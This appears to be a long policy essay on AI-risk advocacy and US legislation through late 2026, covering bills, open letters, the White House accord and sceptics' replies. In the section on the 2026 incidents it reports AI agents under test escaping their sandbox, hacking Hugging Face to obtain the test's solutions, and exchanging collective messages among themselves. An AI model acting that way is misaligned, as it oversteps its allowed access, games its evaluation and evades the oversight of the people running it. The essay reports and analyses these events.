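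She said she was concerned that technology companies could go on exploiting children, musicians and conservatives. Tennessee, her state, had passed a law protecting singers' voices from AI imitation, and child-safety groups had warned that the exceptions in the compromise were too weak to save laws like these. If Amodei had persuaded her, she might have mentioned his transparency standard or his fears about advanced models, but she mentioned neither. The governors are more likely to have had an influence, because they belonged to the party whose votes were in doubt and were defending their own powers.

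Amodei may have helped a little. A senator who wanted to oppose the ban could point out that at least one leading developer did not regard state laws as fatal. But the attorneys general had begun opposing the ban three weeks earlier, and I can't identify a senator who would have voted differently without the article. The coalition's members had different complaints, mostly unrelated to extinction, and they were defending existing law. As with election money, blocking something in Congress takes less agreement than passing it.

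The victory was also incomplete. Later in the year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill, and in December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress also did not pass the federal disclosure standard that Amodei had asked for.

### A scenario and a call for prohibition

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and the United States races China to superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills everybody and one in which the leading American company slows down in time. *AI 2027* gives its forecasts in unusual detail so that readers can check them against events.

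In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027". Advocates rarely get such clear evidence that a senior official has read their work. Douthat asked whether the government could slow development down if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if America paused.

As thought leadership, this was at most half a success, because Vance seems to have come away understanding part of the problem but without a remedy. The administration's AI plan, published in July, was mainly about building faster, though it included some research on controlling AI systems. Fisher and Severini's analysis suggests why a warning can fail in this way. Anyone who believes that AI will transform the world also has a reason to want to develop it first. *AI 2027* may not have made Vance keener to race, since he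 was already worried about China, but it did not give him an alternative that he found convincing.

In October 2025, FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry also signed, which made the statement hard to dismiss as the cause of one party or profession. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, though they had signed the vaguer one-sentence statement of 2023. No major government adopted the proposal in the months that followed.

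The most common objection was the one Vance had raised. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence and argued that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), answers this objection with game theory. It measures the harm from losing control, C, against the benefit of winning the race safely, which it sets at 1, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

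A simplified version with invented odds shows how the argument works. Two equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, it wins 90 percent of the time. The loser gets nothing, and only a winner that raced can cause a catastrophe, which costs both sides C. If the other side pauses, a state compares:

pause: 0.50

race: 0.90 × 0.85 − 0.90 × 0.15 × C = 0.765 − 0.135C

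Pausing is better once C is above about 2. If the other side races, the comparison becomes:

pause: 0.10 − 0.135C

race: 0.425 − 0.15C

Now pausing is better only if C is above about 22. If C is between these two values, both states would keep an agreement to pause, but neither would pause alone. The American Enterprise Institute could therefore be right about a unilateral pause but wrong about a mutual one, provided each government could check that the other was complying.

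Roussel and colleagues, two of whom belong to FLI, also think governments are coming to see C as higher, and cite FLI's letters and opinion polls as evidence. The letters show what the signatories believe, but a leader can read the warnings and still care more about losing to China, as Vance's answer illustrates.

### Jack Clark, David Sacks and the charge of self-interest

A week before FLI's statement, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He described current AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said he was deeply afraid. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company had caused a frenzy of state regulation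 that was hurting start-ups.

The investor Marc Andreessen had already made this accusation in 2023, as Fisher and Severini recount. He divided people who warn about AI into naive ideologues and "self-interested opportunists", company heads who would profit if regulation protected them from competitors. Regulation has this effect in other industries. If complying with a law costs every company $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4 percent of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends 20 percent. The larger company may gain more from the burden on its rivals than it spends on compliance.

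Amodei replied to Sacks within days that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with revenue under $500 million. This answers the claim about start-ups well, since the law spares them its heaviest duties, but it doesn't rule out other commercial motives. SB 53 mostly required things that Anthropic already did. A company that markets itself as careful also benefits when customers worry about carelessness, and describing a product as dangerously powerful advertises its power.

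Hinton and Bengio have given similar warnings without running an AI company, so the warnings can't all be corporate strategy, but that doesn't show whether any particular executive is sincere. The companies' conduct is better evidence. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that the government should license powerful AI models, but a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which had no licensing scheme. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would probably have welcomed that bill. OpenAI's record fits better with wanting credit for being open about risk without taking on legal duties, which is also self-interested, but in a different way from the one Andreessen described.

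Anthropic's record is mixed. It got SB 1047 weakened before giving it lukewarm support, as one would expect from a company protecting itself or from one that thought the first draft was bad. Its opposition to the federal ban on state laws is harder to explain by profit alone, because the ban would have spared it from those laws, and opposing it annoyed an administration that could damage its business. Still, a company may accept that risk to keep employees who joined because of its views on safety. None of this evidence is conclusive about Anthropic's motives, but internal documents comparing a bill's effects on Anthropic and its rivals might be.

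An official can use an executive's warning without settling the question. She can ask what the executive wants her to do, who would pay for it, and whether scientists without shares in the company recommend the same thing. Newsom's expert group recommended a system for incident reporting before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though the group was not entirely disinterested, since Li runs an AI company, World Labs. Amodei and the attorneys general agreed about the federal ban for quite different reasons. An executive who asks for a rule that only his own company could easily meet deserves much less trust, even if he sounds frightened.

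## The warnings of 2026 and what governments did

Until 2025, advocates mostly warned about what AI systems might do in the future. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. That autumn, President Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with six companies. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, and some proposed banning the most advanced AI, but by early December Congress had passed none of the resulting bills.

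| Date in 2026 | Incidents and warnings | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| March | | Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a halt to new data centres |
| May | | Three companies agree to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models |
| July | OpenAI discloses the breach | |
| 28 July | More than 1,000 AI company employees ask for ways to slow development | |
| 3 September | | Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence |
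| 8 September | Jacob Coxon explains why he left Anthropic | Dozens of members of Congress call for action within three days |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower development | |
| 16 September | Twenty organisations write to the Senate | |
| 23–24 September | | Sponsors introduce the ban in both houses |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign an accord |
| 3 November | | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
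| 30 November | Amodei proposes principles for a law | |
| 2–4 December | | Sanders calls AI a national emergency, and three bills on advanced AI are under discussion |

### From the breach to the essays

The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit software flaws. They found a previously unknown flaw in a program between them and the internet, then gained control of more of the system until they reached a machine with internet access. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI thinks they chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store the test's solutions.

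The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In it, 1,171 people at the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. The letter soon had 1,224 signatures. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

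The employees wanted the means to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi praised this choice in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

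Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, was less cautious. He wrote on 8 September that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

Four days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that every leading company first give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately,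 and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate asking for laws rather than commitments. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026), they called for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The signatories included groups focused on catastrophic risk, such as FLI, as well as Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

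### A ban in Congress and an accord at the White House

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The Standard reports that the House version would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. Read literally, this rule might stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

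The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could carry out a plan to disempower humanity. The first part of the definition is broader than usual because it includes AI that only matches people. Researchers generally call that artificial general intelligence, so the bill would ban it too.

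The Alliance for Secure AI had signed the letter to the Senate a week earlier but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Organisations that agreed about the risk were divided over the ban as soon as it was proposed in Congress.

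On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord is not a law, so it imposes no legal penalty on a company that breaks its promise. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, but the signatories accepted that some of the measures might later become law.

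### Congress after the November elections

The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In The Argument's poll before the summer, only 6 percent had named AI as one of their top two issues. AI probably became more important to voters, but the two polls can't show by how much, because voters could call many issues important in the exit poll but could name only two in The Argument's. The exit poll also counted people who were angry about a data centre near their home and had never thought about extinction.

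By 4 December, there were three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator | Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House |
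| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Requirement before release | The model must meet government safety standards | The government must approve the model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors have published only as a discussion draft, comes closest to what the employees and Amodei asked for. It would let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively allow a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, which they consider much too long.

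All three bills look moderate beside the Sanders bill, which came first. This fits the idea that radical demands help moderate ones succeed, but the Democrats' victory could explain the new bills just as well. Congress was also angry about Nvidia, whose chief executive had to answer questions in early December about chip sales to China and his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. WPXI reported that the hearings had increased the sense of urgency about AI in general.

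None of the bills is close to passing. According to WPXI, lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include, whether federal rules should replace state ones, or whether the Senate should have a new committee on AI. Some future committee leaders in the House were lobbying against a special AI panel because it might take over part of their work. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce theirs again.

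Democrats will still need Republican votes. If all 56 members of their Senate majority support a bill, they need four Republicans to reach the usual 60. If Trump then vetoes it, they need two-thirds of each house:

House: 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans

Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans

A few Republicans have shown interest. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas wrote in September that "we need AI to flourish", but he had co-written a bill that would make developers build an off switch into their systems. In November, he became a co-chair of a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members.

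### Incidents, speakers or organisations?

The rise in attention has at least three possible causes: the incidents, the people who gave warnings, and organisations that had spent years preparing arguments and proposals. The dates make some versions of each explanation more plausible than others.

Sanders and Casar announced the ban bill five days before Coxon's post, so the post cannot have caused it. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the summer's incidents as a main reason for the bill. It mentions hacks by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". Common Dreams reported that on the day of the announcement, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have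 a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Amodei and the 20 organisations also cited the incidents.

However, Sanders was already responding to warnings about AI before the incidents. He proposed his halt to new data centres in March, four months before the breach. The first finding in his Senate office's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that "leading experts and industry leaders have warned about catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. The breach may explain why he moved from a halt on data centres to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

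Coxon is more likely to have caused the surge of interest among other members. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, credits his post with starting a "frenzy". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress the day after the post appeared. OpenAI had disclosed the breach about seven weeks earlier. But Congress spends most of August away from Washington, and investigators published the agents' messages only late that month, so some members may have been reacting to the breach after a delay. The news also spread slowly among the public; most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it.

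Earlier warnings seem to have had much less effect. In January, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Yet in March, Sanders complained that AI had received "far too little serious discussion" in Washington (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). He was promoting a bill, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but the contrast with September is large. Coxon's claim that insiders feared their own technology was probably easier to believe after one company's technology had attacked another company. If the surge needed both the breach and the post, nobody can divide the credit between them.

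Sanders gave his own reasons in a Senate speech on 2 December, which NDTV Profit reproduces. He mentioned cyberattacks, opinion polls and local votes against data centres. He said the "even more important issue" was that AI might escape human control, and told his audience to listen to experts on this rather than take his opinion. He then quoted ten named people and the employees' letter. The ten included Hubinger and Marks, who had spoken up in support of Coxon, though Sanders did not mention Coxon.

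Sanders's speech shows that the warnings reached him but not that they changed his mind, because he had wanted to slow AI development since at least March. Rishi Sunak's use of the 2023 extinction statement is evidence of the same limited kind.

Sanders named no think tank or campaign group, but organisations can have influence without being named in a speech. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the employees' letter. They had probably started before OpenAI disclosed the breach, because the letter does not mention it and collecting more than 1,000 signatures in the week after the disclosure would have been difficult.

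The letter's main phrase then spread. Amodei linked to the letter and called the goal of his own plan "pacing the frontier", and Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier". Thought leadership is supposed to spread ideas in this way, though the spread is not usually this easy to trace. But the phrase may have been spreading before the letter was published. On the day the letter came out, Altman was already saying in an interview that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). He may have seen the text in advance, or the phrase may have been common inside the companies.

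There is less evidence of what influenced the ban. FLI had called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, and ControlAI had been sharing a draft bill with congressional offices. Both came before the Sanders bill, but so did other proposals for a ban, so the timing is only weak evidence that either influenced it. The three December bills largely match what the 20 organisations asked for, except that the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. This match is also weak evidence of influence, because many Democrats already wanted strong rules and opposed weakening state laws.

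In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto raises the possibility that an "orchestrated campaign" was behind Coxon's post, but gives no evidence of one and calls the question irrelevant. Such a campaign would matter here, because some of the credit given to a speaker would then belong to an organisation.

The incidents probably did the most to change what lawmakers were willing to propose, while Coxon's post better explains why so many lawmakers spoke in the same week. The organisations contributed most clearly by having wording and demands ready, as Kingdon's theory recommends. None of this shows how much would have happened if any one of the incidents, the post or the organisations had been absent.

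### What public warnings and private talks produced

Public warnings came before several strong bills that have not passed. Talks between company leaders and the White House produced a weak agreement that took effect without Congress. The agreement needed the consent of only the President and six company leaders, whereas a law has to pass both houses, so the order in which they came is little evidence of which route is better.

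The two routes also overlapped. The accord's promise of an independent auditor resembles the first step in Amodei's essay, which had appeared 17 days before the accord he also signed. But he had proposed evaluators with permanent, employee-like access who would monitor how a company trains its models as well as test the finished ones. An outside auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the accord, so if the essay influenced it, the signatories adopted a much weaker version of his proposal.

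Private agreements can also make it easier to argue for a law. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department for testing before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Hashim and colleagues think the licensing system in Schiff's bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A senator who supports the bill can therefore argue that companies already accept something like it.

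The accord could equally make a law less likely, because opponents can point to it and claim that the companies are already under control. The 20 organisations had tried to answer this argument in advance by writing that voluntary transparency would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". The first real test comes on 31 December, the deadline that a White House body called the SI Force has set for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors. If a company misses it, the White House's response will show whether it is willing to pressure companies without a law.

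Voluntary restraint also binds only those who agree to it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors. The next day, Amazon, which had not signed the accord, released a large model that anyone can download and modify (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Anthropic's delay placed no limit on its competitors, though the release does not show that Amazon was careless.

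Amodei seems to agree that voluntary steps are not enough. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI, which he considered neither possible nor desirable. The Sanders bill would require a pause, so an official who quotes Amodei to support it is using his account of the problem but rejecting his remedy.

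Public campaigning is growing. At the end of November, protesters held a March Against AI Extinction in London. That week in the United States, a new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign, which costs at least a million dollars, is modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The group's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a halt would give Congress time to write good laws.

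### The sceptics and the replies

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that fears of an AI takeover are overblown and that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". If a few companies control the systems people get their information from, they will control much of what people learn about the world. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would make this worse.

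Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites a survey of AI researchers in which, by his account, the typical respondent saw about a 10 percent chance that the technology would kill everyone. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reports both his view and LeCun's. The survey suggests that LeCun's confidence is unusual, but it doesn't address his concern about central control. A licensing system would give officials and a few large companies more power over AI. Its supporters could reply that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the most advanced work without one, as Alberto argues, and that a regulator at least answers to an elected government.

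Other sceptics distrust the speakers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, which gave critics a new reason to allege self-interest. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in late November that people could lose control of superintelligence. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, criticised Wang for not saying that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic's delay partly answers this kind of criticism, because the company gave up time in a race it wants to win. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still finds Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

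Some lawmakers were also unconvinced. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. But the lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, because its staff could learn the subject and "do that work for me". Hall and Deardorff's theory starts from this shortage of staff time. The lawmaker's position also suggests that an advocate who cannot persuade an office about extinction may still get its support for a practical proposal.

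The Trump administration's main objection is that the United States is in a race. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. One of his executive orders rules out compulsory licences for new models. Casar replied that no other industry may rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. His bill would also require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but it would pause American development before any country had signed one. The administration's objection is therefore stronger against the Sanders bill than against Amodei's plan, which would slow development while keeping restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

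China may not accept Amodei's plan either. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep American control, according to Alberto. That reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while going without the best chips. In a newspaper article on 2 September, Steinhauser had called for Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement on AI. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
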